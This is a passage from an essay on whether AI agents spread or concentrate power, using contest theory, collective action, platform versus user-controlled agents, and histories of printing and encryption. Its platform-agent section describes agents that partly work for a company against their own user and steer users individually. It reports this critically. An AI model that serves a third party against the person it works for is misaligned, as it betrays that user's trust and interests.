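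The formula somewhat overstates the big spender's advantage. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent, and somebody has to recognize the successful one. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of adding very similar agents shrank quickly, while diverse teams could outperform larger, more uniform ones. A poorer group might do better with a few different open models than with many copies of one.

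Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents while inequality persists in the most valuable uses. A basic agent may be enough for a task with a fixed standard, such as filling in a benefits form correctly, but it may not be enough to beat somebody else's agent. People with few alternatives may also depend more on their agents, so poor service or an outage would hurt them more.

One remedy they discuss is "universal basic agency," under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones or more of them. This resembles adding 3 units to each side, which raises the citizens' group's share from 0.10 to 0.25. The firm could cancel that gain by tripling its effort from 12 units to 36, bringing the group's share back to 0.10. A guaranteed minimum would still help with the benefits form, where nobody is competing.

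### Small groups, large groups and the cost of organizing

Citizens also have to organize before they can spend any effort as a group. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake usually organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

Suppose a proposed rule would take $10 a year from each of 2 million customers and divide the $20 million equally among four firms. A campaign for or against the rule costs $500,000. Any one firm could pay for the campaign and still be $4.5 million ahead after a year. No customer would spend $500,000 to save $10. The customers could pay 25 cents each, but those who paid nothing would also save the $10 if the campaign succeeded, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Economists call this free riding. Olson argued that large groups overcome it mainly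 through compulsion or through benefits that only members receive, such as a trade union's insurance.

If an agent could run the campaign in this example for $8, a single customer would gain by paying for it alone. This works best when the campaign has a fixed cost, as with a complaint that a regulator must investigate. When each side is trying to outdo the other, the firms can buy agents too, which raises the cost of winning again.

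In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier hopes agents will do much more for large groups. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts by private bargaining if bargaining were easy enough. Today the people living near a factory rarely bargain with it, because finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing a deal take too much time and money. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents almost instantly forming a "powerful digital union to counterbalance concentrated wealth" and naming a price for accepting more pollution.

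In another of Krier's examples, a developer wants to build something that the neighbors dislike. Each homeowner's agent privately reports the smallest payment its owner would accept, and software turns the reports into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier says that homeowners wouldn't benefit from exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated claim might lead the developer to reject the offer. That seems right for most of them, but if everyone must agree, the price has to satisfy the most reluctant homeowner, who can raise it by exaggerating. Krier suggests charging people a fee based on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but would need an authority to collect it.

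In housing, the stronger side can also be a small group of citizens rather than a firm. Krier notes that a few homeowners may gain a lot by blocking a building, while many people who would have paid lower rents don't know what they are losing. The homeowners are the small group in Olson's theory. Agents that helped both sides could weaken the homeowners' control over the neighborhood, if the would-be tenants learned that they had something to bargain for.

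Krier concedes that bargaining depends on who starts with which rights. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because they need cash. Krier would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and proposes public agents or computing credits for people who cannot pay. The state is a harder problem, because a ruler can later break a bargain with citizens and no outside court can enforce it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make this more politically damaging, but they would not help much against a ruler who also controls the auditors.

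Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, also see agents as a way to mobilize collective power against companies and governments, provided that democratic states adequately support open and decentralized access to frontier models. They also describe how agents could reduce powerful people's need to organize others. A leader who wants to abuse power usually needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. An obedient bureaucracy of AI agents would remove that check. Citizens might then lose one of their main sources of leverage even if they were better organized than ever.

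### Why personal agents may not be enough

Giving every citizen a personal agent would not by itself solve Olson's problem. Agents make it easier for people to find each other and negotiate, but free riding comes from the members' incentives. An agent that faithfully served one customer might advise that customer to let the other 2 million pay for the campaign, and might justify not contributing better than the customer could.

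Conditional pledges could help. Each customer's agent might pledge 25 cents, payable only if enough others pledge too. Nobody would then risk paying for a campaign that never starts. Customers could still hold back and hope that others fill the quota, so the scheme works best when each person believes their pledge might be needed to reach it.

A company can coordinate its agents more easily because it can give them all one goal, let them share everything they learn, and overrule them when they disagree. The residents' agents serve people who want different things. For example, one resident would accept the factory for $500, while another wants it gone no matter how much money is offered. Agents could also reduce a company's own coordination problems, such as departments that compete and information that never reaches the right person. Both sides can therefore use agents to organize, and it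 isn't obvious that the larger, looser group gains more from them.

Organizing could also have less effect once agents make it easy. A council that receives 10,000 signatures learns much less about how strongly people care if agents collected them overnight than if volunteers spent months doing so. A reader of Krier's essay raised this objection, giving the example of job applicants who use AI to send many tailored résumés, which makes it harder for employers to find a good match. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) likewise expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting easier but also to congest markets, and they leave the net effect as an empirical question.

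These difficulties leave an important role for organizations that can bind their members, such as unions, residents' associations and elected councils. An agent that served the whole organization could pursue one agreed plan. Members would still have to argue about the plan, and Lazar and Cuéllar think they should. In their view, people can't hand over setting agendas or making final choices without losing much of what makes democracy worthwhile.

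### Whether the agent serves its user

All of this assumes that an agent works for the person using it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) questions this. It distinguishes platform agents, which a platform company controls and designs to serve its own interests, from agent advocates, which users control and which act only for them. An agent advocate is like a good lawyer, who represents one client. A platform agent works for a company such as Amazon, which stands between buyers and sellers, sets many of the terms on which they deal, and takes a cut.

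Whose interests an agent serves could matter even in a simple contest. Suppose the citizens' group and the firm each get an agent worth 3 units, but the firm's business partner runs the group's agent, and 1 of its 3 units works for the firm. The group then has 3 units against 13, so its share is 0.19 instead of the 0.25 it would have if the whole agent worked for it. The group is still better off than without the agent, which is one reason people might keep using an agent that partly works against them.

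Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to learn almost as much about their users as a close friend would know. A company could use this knowledge to steer each person individually, whereas today's targeted advertising relies on small statistical effects across millions of people. Users who let an agent do their shopping would also compare fewer products themselves, making it easier for the company to favor its own. Leaving would get harder every year, because a new agent would have to learn everything the old one had learned.

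They expect platform agents to come first unless somebody intervenes. The platforms already have the users and their data, they need a return on billions of dollars of investment, and they can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. OpenAI and xAI also aim to become platforms, so new companies might change who is in charge without giving users more control.

An agent advocate would run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud. It could gather posts from several social networks into one feed, or connect friends who use different messaging services. Users could then leave a platform more easily because they would keep their contacts.

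Kapoor and colleagues propose three interventions to make such agents possible:

- **Public access to compute and independent models.** They want democracies to fund models that platforms do not own, and affordable computing to run them. An advocate that relies on a closed model could stop serving its user if the developer changed its strategy.
- **Open standards for interoperability and safety.** Agents from different makers need common ways to communicate. They also need credentials that identify who is responsible for them, and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion.
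- **Market regulation.** Competition authorities could stop platforms from blocking users' agents, perhaps require them to provide technical access, and make sure that people can take their data to another provider.

The regulation may be the most urgent of these. Strong open models have become easier to get since 2025, as Kimi K3 shows, but a user's agent is of little use for shopping if shops can refuse to deal with it. Amazon's legal threat over Perplexity's Comet browser was about this kind of access. Even an independent agent like Comet belongs to a company with its own reasons to favor some sellers over others.

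Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that makers of agent advocates could later turn those agents into platform agents to earn the same profits. Many earlier attempts to decentralize the internet failed, and people may simply prefer the convenience of an agent from a company they already use. No developer can yet guarantee that an agent will stay loyal to its user. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents lie on a spectrum between platform agents and advocates, and that moving some way toward advocates would still help.

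They also suggest that users could limit inequality between agents by telling their own to deal only with others of about the same ability. This would protect a shopper who can go to another seller, but a tenant in a town with one large landlord could not so easily refuse to deal with a more capable agent.

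## The printing press in Europe

Yann LeCun compares restricting AI to banning the printing press, implying that printing took power away from the few. Between about 1450 and 1650, printing did help break the Catholic Church's religious monopoly in much of Europe. But princes gained much of the power the Church lost, and the peasants who used the press against their lords were crushed.

### How presses spread and what they made cheaper

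Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of the 1,811 European cities covered by *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011). *What is an Incunabulum?* (Fourie) estimates that they produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years, while *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) cites nearly eight million books by 1500.

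Few laws restricted who could become a printer, but the expense kept people out. Dittmar calculates that a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Paper was also expensive and books took time to sell, so most printers needed a rich backer, and many travelled from town to town looking for one.

A scribe had to write out every copy of a book, whereas a printer set the type once. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019), a study of what printers in European cities produced between 1454 and 1600, gives the example of an Italian press that in 1483 spent 3 florins to typeset every 20 pages of Plato's dialogues, then printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe could charge 1 florin to write out one copy of 20 pages.

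At those rates, an eight-page pamphlet would cost 0.4 florins to copy by hand. Setting it in type would cost 1.2 florins, as much as three handwritten copies, but only 0.0012 florins per copy in a run of 1,000. The printer also had to pay for paper, ink and presswork, so the real saving was much smaller than these figures imply. Dittmar reports that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Rubin reports a fall of around 85%, helped by cheaper paper and oil-based ink.

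Pamphlets suited religious and political argument better than books. Rubin describes them as about eight pages long, easy to hide, and written to be read aloud to people who could not read. Carting paper across Europe was expensive, so a printer in Strasbourg who wanted to sell a pamphlet from Wittenberg usually reprinted it. No author or ruler could recall a text once printers in several cities had copied it.

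### Printing and the growth of cities

Dittmar tested whether printing made cities more prosperous. Few records of income survive, so he used population instead, reasoning that people moved to cities where they could earn a living. He compared cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not, controlling for size, location, universities and local institutions. Both groups had grown at similar rates in the 1400s, but over the next century the printing cities grew to be about 21% larger (0.19 log points) than they would otherwise have been.

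Most of the benefit went to ports. Among ports, Dittmar found that those with an early press grew by an extra 1.39 log points in the 1500s, making them four times as large as they would have been without one. That estimate rests on just 16 printing ports and is probably too high. Away from the coast, the advantage was 0.10 log points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Dittmar attributes this to printed books teaching commercial skills, which were worth most where trade was cheapest. Printers sold hundreds of manuals on currency conversion, interest and bookkeeping. A merchant who already had ships and credit could do more with such a manual than a farm laborer could, which fits Toyama's account of amplification. But some poor people gained a great deal. Thomas Platter wandered Europe penniless, started school at 18 and worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books. He taught himself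 Greek and Hebrew and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

### Early presses and the spread of Protestantism

In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar and professor, published an attack on Church abuses, including the sale of indulgences, which believers bought to shorten their time in purgatory. By 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. His movement became the Reformation, which split western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches.

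Rubin tested whether cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to turn Protestant. Printers went where they expected customers, and the Church was one of their best early ones, so presses may have clustered in cities where it was strong and conversion was slow. A simple comparison could therefore understate the effect of the press. Dittmar, who studied city growth, faced the opposite problem because printers might have picked cities that were about to grow anyway.

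Both economists used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that changes a city's chance of getting a press but has no other effect on the outcome. Good type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and most early printers had learned the secret from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Nobody published instructions until 1540. Printers carried the technique outward from Mainz, so a nearby city was more likely to get an early press than an equally attractive city far away.

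Dittmar's calculation shows how the method works. He found that when distance from Mainz rose by one log unit, which means multiplying it by about 2.7, a city's chance of having an early press fell by 6 percentage points. Its growth in the 1500s fell by 0.03 log points. If distance affected growth only through printing, the effect of a press is the second number divided by the first:

0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5

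Unrounded figures give 0.58 log points, which would make a printing city nearly 80% larger by 1600. Rubin used the same approach with conversion to Protestantism as the outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of an early press, ordinary comparison | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| City growth, 1500–1600 (Dittmar) | 0.19 log points | 0.58 log points |
| Protestant by 1530 (Rubin) | No significant effect | 52.1 percentage points |
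| Protestant by 1560 (Rubin) | 9.4 percentage points | 43.6 percentage points |
| Protestant by 1600 (Rubin) | 11.0 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points |

The published version (Rubin 2014) estimates an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. Rubin thinks early presses lost influence because more cities acquired presses, the Catholic Church fought back, and politics came to matter more.

### Doubts about the Mainz method

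The instrument makes every estimate in the table much larger, so the results depend heavily on whether it is valid. Rubin plausibly explains the increase by arguing that ordinary comparisons understate the effect of printing, because cities under strong Church influence got presses early and converted late. But if cities near Mainz were more open to Protestantism for some reason other than printing, the estimates would include the effect of that openness too.

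To check the result, Dittmar repeated the calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg instead of Mainz, and found no significant effect for any of them. He also found no significant link between growth and distance from Mainz in the 1400s, before printing could have made much difference.

The check on the 1400s leaves open the possibility that cities near Mainz were already growing faster before they had presses. Growth in that century fell by an estimated 0.05 log points per log unit of distance from Mainz, compared with 0.03 in the 1500s. The larger estimate was not statistically significant because it was less precise. However, when Dittmar compared cities within the same country, he found the opposite pattern for the 1400s, which was also not significant.

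Rubin's and Dittmar's results also do not fit together well. In Rubin's sample of cities, distance from Mainz does not predict growth in the 1500s. This helps Rubin, who needs to rule out prosperity as the real cause of conversion, but Dittmar's result depends on distance predicting growth. Dittmar's estimate of 0.58 is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to about 1.1. Printing probably helped Protestantism spread, especially early on, but the size of the effect is much too uncertain for a figure as precise as 52.1.

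### Competition among printers

A town with a press did not always have printers willing to take risks. According to Dittmar and Seabold, close to 40% of printing cities had a single firm, and where there were several, they often formed cartels. A printer with a comfortable business and no competitors had little reason to upset the bishop, but one with rivals might print Luther's work because it sold.

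To test this, Dittmar and Seabold identified the firm behind each book from the inscriptions printers left in their work. They classified religious texts as Protestant or Catholic by their wording. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a summary of an early version of the research, describes a sample of more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Cities with more firms just before the Reformation later printed more Protestant material, even after accounting for the amount and subjects of their earlier printing.

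Cities with more competition among printers might have differed in other ways, such as having a more argumentative population. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at cities where a printer had died shortly before 1517. A death often broke up a cartel and let new firms in, and its timing had nothing to do with Luther. The added competition again led to more religious printing, and the effect was strongest for Protestant works.

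They also found that cities with more Protestant printing in the first years were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which expanded public services and set up public schools. City councils wrote and enforced those laws. Rubin notes that much of the pressure for reform in the northern trading cities came from middling townspeople who were wealthy but had little political power. These changes shifted power away from the Church and mostly benefited people who already had some money and organization.

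### Where the Church's wealth went

Princes gained even more. *Religious competition and reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) attributes this to a change in bargaining power. Rulers wanted religious leaders to declare their rule legitimate. While only the Catholic Church could do this, it could demand a lot in return: land, tax exemptions and political influence. Protestant preachers asked for less and also supplied legal arguments for taking over monasteries.

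In the 2017 version of the study, Cantoni and colleagues traced 3,094 monasteries and counted how many were open within 25 kilometers of each German town. The number had fallen by more than two-thirds by 1600 near towns whose lords became Protestant, but much less near towns whose lords stayed Catholic. The trends in the two groups had been very similar before 1517.

Protestant theologians had wanted monastic wealth to pay for pastors, schools and poor relief, and some of it did. The Electorate of Saxony, for example, put monastic wealth into a common fund for orphans and the poor. But Cantoni and colleagues found that the ruler had enriched himself significantly in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories they examined. The ruler of Hesse kept 40% of its monastic wealth, and by 1565 income from monastery lands made up about a seventh of state revenue. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned one monastery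 into a summer residence and another into a home for his brother.

Educated people also moved away from Church careers. Cantoni and colleagues compared graduates of universities that became Protestant with those of universities that remained Catholic, before and after 1517. Before the Reformation, around 57% of graduates took a first job in the Church. At the Protestant universities, this share then fell by 11 to 13 percentage points relative to the Catholic ones. Theology degrees also became rarer. The share of graduates whose first job was in administration rose by about 5 points from around 10%, though this could be due to chance.

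From the mid-1500s, German towns built fewer churches and more palaces and administrative buildings, as money moved from religious to secular uses. The change was sharpest in Protestant areas.

These results measure the effects of the Reformation, and printing was only one of its causes. Princes had been fighting the Church over land and appointments for centuries, and some Catholic rulers also took Church property. The press helped create a competitor to the Church, and rulers were best placed to benefit from the competition. Something similar could happen with AI if competition among developers mainly lowered prices for their largest customers.

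### The Peasants' War and the Twelve Articles

The rebels of 1524–25 tried to use the same press. In early 1525 Sebastian Lotzer, a furrier and lay preacher in Memmingen, condensed more than 300 peasant grievances into a short pamphlet, the Twelve Articles. In the text, translated as *Grievances and Demands*, the peasants ask to choose and dismiss their own pastors, to be released from serfdom, and to use woods and streams that lords had taken. They offer to withdraw any demand shown to be against Scripture.

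The pamphlet went through about 25 printings within weeks, and Bader (2016) puts the total at about 25,000 copies in two months. People with little money had got their demands read across much of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered Germany. A century earlier, making that many copies would have required a huge number of scribes.

The peasants' opponents could print as well. Luther first answered the Twelve Articles with a call for peace that criticized both sides. As the revolt grew violent, he added a tract urging the princes to strike the rebels down. In her introduction to Luther's *Against the Bands of Peasants* (2025), an Oxford edition of the tract, Rahel Micklich describes how printers in Erfurt, Nuremberg and elsewhere, some of whom wanted to embarrass Luther, soon issued it without the call for peace that had originally accompanied it.

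The tract came out at almost the same time as the battle of Frankenhausen on 15 May 1525, in which the princes' troops killed 5,000 to 7,000 peasants. More than 100,000 peasants died in the war, according to Carleton College's *12 Articles of the Upper Swabian Peasants*, and the survivors faced harsher rule.

Printing helped the peasants in the German Peasants' War of 1524–25 agree on what they wanted, but it could not give them the cavalry, artillery and trained soldiers that decided the war. The peasants also depended on townspeople to write and print for them. Nobody knows how far the revolt would have got without printing, so its defeat does not show that printing was useless to weak groups.

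### Licenses, monopolies and banned books

Rulers mostly left printing alone in its early decades. Dittmar and Seabold describe a trade outside the guild rules, and some cities restricted religious printing only after Protestant books appeared. In 1521 the Edict of Worms condemned Luther as a heretic and banned his writings. The ban was hard to enforce because the Empire consisted of many territories and free cities, and a printer needed only one of them to tolerate his work.

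Later controls went further. In 1559 the papacy issued its first general Index of Prohibited Books, which told Catholics what they must not print or read. Two years earlier, Mary I of England had given a charter to the Stationers' Company, a guild of London printers and booksellers, that largely limited printing to its members and let the company search workshops and seize illegal books. In exchange for policing the book trade for the crown, established printers got protection from newcomers. David Sacks fears a similar bargain between governments and leading AI companies.

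The effect of such controls is hard to measure because authorities tended to impose them where forbidden books were already selling, so a simple comparison might make censorship look as if it caused heresy. Dittmar and Seabold avoided this problem by measuring competition before the Reformation, when there was little religious censorship.

Their findings suggest why a ruler might prefer a few licensed printers to many independent ones. The historian Andrew Pettegree, whom they quote, similarly writes that in controlled markets "the free flow of innovative theological speculation was greatly inhibited." This evidence about licensing is indirect, though, and a small group of printers could still publish banned books if their city council protected them.

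### How far the comparison with AI goes

Printing supports part of each claim about AI agents. Cheap copying helped bring down a monopoly that had lasted for centuries, which fits the dispersal claim. The largest measured gains then went to princes, who had the courts, soldiers and officials to use the opportunity, which fits the concentration claim. Whether power seems to have spread out or become more concentrated may therefore depend on whether a historian studies the Church or the peasants of Hesse.

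We cannot tell from one case which pattern is more common. Germany was unusually divided politically, so dissenting printers could move elsewhere, whereas a single strong government might have suppressed them. We also cannot observe how Europe would have developed without printing.

The biggest difference from printing may be that agents can do the work themselves. A pamphlet could tell a peasant what the law ought to be, but an agent might draft his lawsuit, so agents could be more useful to weak groups than printing was. Yet princes needed educated people to run the lands they had seized, which gave those people leverage. Lazar and Cuéllar fear that agents would remove this kind of leverage.

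## Public access to encryption

Printing helped dissenters spread texts that rulers wanted to suppress, but officials could still open the letters people used to organize. Encryption protects such messages by scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. Since the 1970s, strong encryption has spread from armies and banks to anyone with a computer. Encryption is a close precedent for open weights because it is software that anyone can copy and that governments tried to restrict.

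### Why a cheap key can resist an expensive attack

Two people using an older cipher first had to agree on a secret key, which meant meeting in person or trusting a courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. Each person's software creates two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message that only the private key can unscramble. Working out the private key from the public one should take too long to be practical.

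In everyday use, two devices use public-key methods to agree on an ordinary secret key, then scramble their messages with it. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the possible secret keys one by one. Lengthening the key adds almost no computation for its user, but each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about a second and every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but trying every 128-bit key would take about 11 billion billion years.

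For more than 2,000 years, code makers competed with code breakers, and the side with more skill and resources tended to win. According to Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, this changed in the 1970s, when it first became conceivable that someone with a modest computer could keep a message secret from a government.

In contest theory terms, encryption weights the defender's effort so heavily that the attacker's larger budget hardly matters. Agents do not favor the weaker side in this way, because an opponent with more chips can get more work out of the same open model. Encryption is therefore an unusually favorable case for the claim that wide access disperses power, and if it has dispersed power less than hoped, that should lower expectations for agents.

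### From a 1976 paper to messaging apps

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) quotes Diffie's later testimony that he was worried about privacy in a world where people would have intimate relationships with others they had never met. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found much the same methods a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997.

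In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon appeared on computers abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a munition that required an export license, so federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years. Supporters published the program's code as a book, which people could legally export and scan back into a computer. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges, and by then nobody could have recalled the copies.

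The Clinton administration tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The encryption was strong, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. Hardly anyone bought the chips. Rogaway calls the project a complete failure and credits campaign groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation with helping to defeat it.

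Export rules lasted longer, and for much of the 1990s American companies could freely sell only weak encryption abroad, often with 40-bit keys. Software firms complained that foreign rivals would take their customers, and online shops needed a safe way to accept card numbers. In 2000 the government dropped most of the limits on ordinary commercial products. Activists had won with help from an industry that wanted the same change for commercial reasons. Campaigners for open weights have similar allies in the chip and cloud companies that signed Microsoft's letter.

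In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents on mass surveillance by the American and British governments. Technology companies responded by encrypting much more of their traffic. In 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users, which meant that only the devices at each end of a conversation held the keys. The method came from the small open-source project behind the Signal app. Facebook Messenger began making end-to-end encryption the default in 2023.

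### The predictions of the 1990s

The cypherpunks, an activist movement that began in the late 1980s, expected encryption to weaken governments and other established institutions. The FBI warned throughout the 1990s that strong encryption would cripple wiretapping.

| Prediction | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| People will be able to keep their messages secret from governments | Billions can, mostly through apps that a few companies control |
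| Untraceable digital money will escape regulation | Cryptocurrencies spread, but public transaction records let police trace many payments |
| Anonymous markets will make copyright meaningless | Piracy continues, but film companies also use encryption to control copying |
| Encryption will leave the police blind | Police lost access to some messages but gained location records, online backups and other data |

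Narayanan concludes that the activists beat the government but their victory did "miserably little to save privacy." He separates encryption for security, such as protecting a card payment, from encryption for privacy. Encryption for security succeeded because the buyer, the shop and the bank all wanted it, whereas encryption for privacy often sets users against companies or governments that want their data. The cypherpunks also hoped to overthrow the balance of power, but he argues that few people in democracies want tools for this because their governments broadly have their consent. He sees more use for such tools under oppressive regimes, where many people have used Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, to get around censorship.

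More modest privacy tools also struggled. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, Narayanan (2013) attributes this to several obstacles, rejecting the common explanation that nobody wants privacy. One obstacle is that managing encryption keys is too hard. In a 1999 study, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP, and only a third succeeded. Another obstacle is financial, because much of the digital economy depends on collecting personal data. Narayanan doubts that anything short of regulation could change that.

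He also noticed that people had stopped relying on machines they controlled and now trusted brands such as Google and Amazon. This probably made them safer from thieves, since the companies' servers were much better protected than a typical phone, but it left the companies in charge.

Narayanan wrote that encryption would fail with consumers unless key management became completely invisible. WhatsApp made it invisible and succeeded, which supports his claim. His view that it is nonsensical to design systems that treat the service provider as an adversary has held up less well, because WhatsApp's owner cannot normally read users' messages. Users still depend on the company to write the app honestly, keep it updated and leave the encryption on.

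Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, thinks conventional encryption tends to empower ordinary people because it is easy to share and needs no expensive resources. Whether it does so depends on the system around it. If a film company streams an encrypted film to a device whose owner cannot access the key, the encryption empowers the company. In identity-based encryption, a person's email address can serve as their public key, which is convenient, but a central authority issues everyone's private keys and could read everything. A government could get the same access by pressuring or hacking that authority alone.

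Rogaway puts more of the blame on cryptographers. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a way to hide who is writing to whom, but mainstream cryptographers largely left the problem to other researchers and worked on more abstract puzzles. An NSA employee who attended one of their conferences in 1992 found no new ciphers or attacks to worry about and wrote, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

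Narayanan's and Rogaway's explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Better tools will achieve little without regulation if companies' incentives are the main obstacle, whereas more work on the right tools could help if researchers have neglected them. The spread of encrypted messaging after 2013 suggests that both incentives and tools matter, since a small project supplied the tool but a company with a billion users had to adopt it. Open-weight agents may depend on large companies in the same way if most people use them only inside somebody else's product.

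### How states got around encryption

Adi Shamir, who co-invented the RSA public-key system, observed that attackers usually bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. Gutmann (2014) calls this Shamir's law. An intelligence agency that cannot decrypt a message can hack the phone and read the message on its screen, or steal the keys. Rogaway gives the example of spies who broke into Gemalto, a SIM card maker, to take the keys that protect mobile calls.

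Encryption also leaves most metadata exposed, meaning the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Metadata can be enough to map a protest movement without reading its members' messages. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata." If a company can read its users' data, a court or ministry can order it to hand the data over.

Some of these methods are expensive. Gutmann (2016), in *Crypto Won't Save You Either*, puts the budget of Bullrun, an NSA program for defeating encryption, at $250–300 million a year. He considered this a bargain for the agency, since a single F-35 fighter cost $100–200 million, but few other organizations could have afforded it.

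The main reply to the pessimists is that encryption still made mass surveillance harder. An October 2013 Washington Post report based on Snowden's documents provides some evidence. On one day in 2012, the NSA collected 444,743 email address books from Yahoo but only 33,697 from Gmail. Gmail encrypted users' connections by default and Yahoo did not, which the reporters suggested as a possible reason for the gap. The gap may also have other causes, because the two services had different users and the agency may have had better access to some networks than others.

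Officials' complaints also support this. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, complained in 2016 that Snowden's disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. That year the FBI paid a contractor to break into a gunman's locked iPhone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said this cost $900,000.

Breaking into phones can be much cheaper than that, but the cost still rises with the number of targets. At $1,000 a phone, reading the messages of 10 million people would cost $10 billion, roughly the NSA's 2013 budget of $10.3 billion. Copying unencrypted traffic from a cable costs little more for 10 million people than for a thousand. Encryption therefore does more to stop a government from reading a whole population's messages than to protect a dissident it has already singled out. Encryption does much less to stop governments from collecting metadata,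 which remains cheap. Rogaway wrote in 2015 that it had become cheaper to watch everyone than to work out whom to watch.

### Britain's order to Apple

Most people rely on a few platforms for encryption, so a government can weaken it for millions of them by giving one company an order. Apple normally encrypts the data customers store on iCloud but keeps the keys, so it can comply with lawful police requests. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys for most of their data, including backups and photos, on their own devices. Apple then cannot read that data even if a court orders it to.

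In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to this data for users anywhere in the world. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to help investigators. Later that month Apple began withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from British users instead of building a means of access.

Apple challenged the order, and the government argued that even the existence of the case should be secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected that argument in April. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. But Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, a timeline by one of the groups suing the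 government, cites a press report that Apple had received a second notice covering only "British users." According to the tribunal's judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), Apple's first case ended in October 2025 after a change of circumstances, and the company brought another in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026, three judges confirmed that the UK government had given Apple an encryption notice, rejecting the government's claim that admitting this would harm national security (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The notice's contents remain secret. The judges have not decided whether it is lawful, and a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027.

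The government replied that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the same should be true online. It also argued that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety. That argument has some force, because Apple designed the feature and decided who could have it, which is a lot of power for one company to hold over its customers' privacy. But the government used its own power in secret, and for almost two years it would not confirm to Parliament that the order existed.

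The order has affected some users more than others. By late November, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and existing users would eventually have to turn it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). People in most other countries could still use it. Skilled British users can also encrypt files with free software before uploading them, which a notice to Apple does not prevent. The public still has access to encryption, but getting the strongest protection for a phone's backup now takes more effort and knowledge in Britain.

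### Weaknesses found by unreleased AI models

The British government tried to use the law to get around Apple's encryption, but someone who finds a flaw in the mathematics may not need a company's help. Attacking a 128-bit key takes a huge amount of computation if the attacker knows no shortcut, but AI models have begun to find shortcuts.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and Anthropic published details of both.

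Anthropic (2026) reported more serious findings on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed," but are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

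The companies reported their findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They did not name any algorithms or explain how hard an attack would be, so outsiders cannot tell which of their own systems are most exposed. They also did not mention anyone using the weaknesses to read messages.

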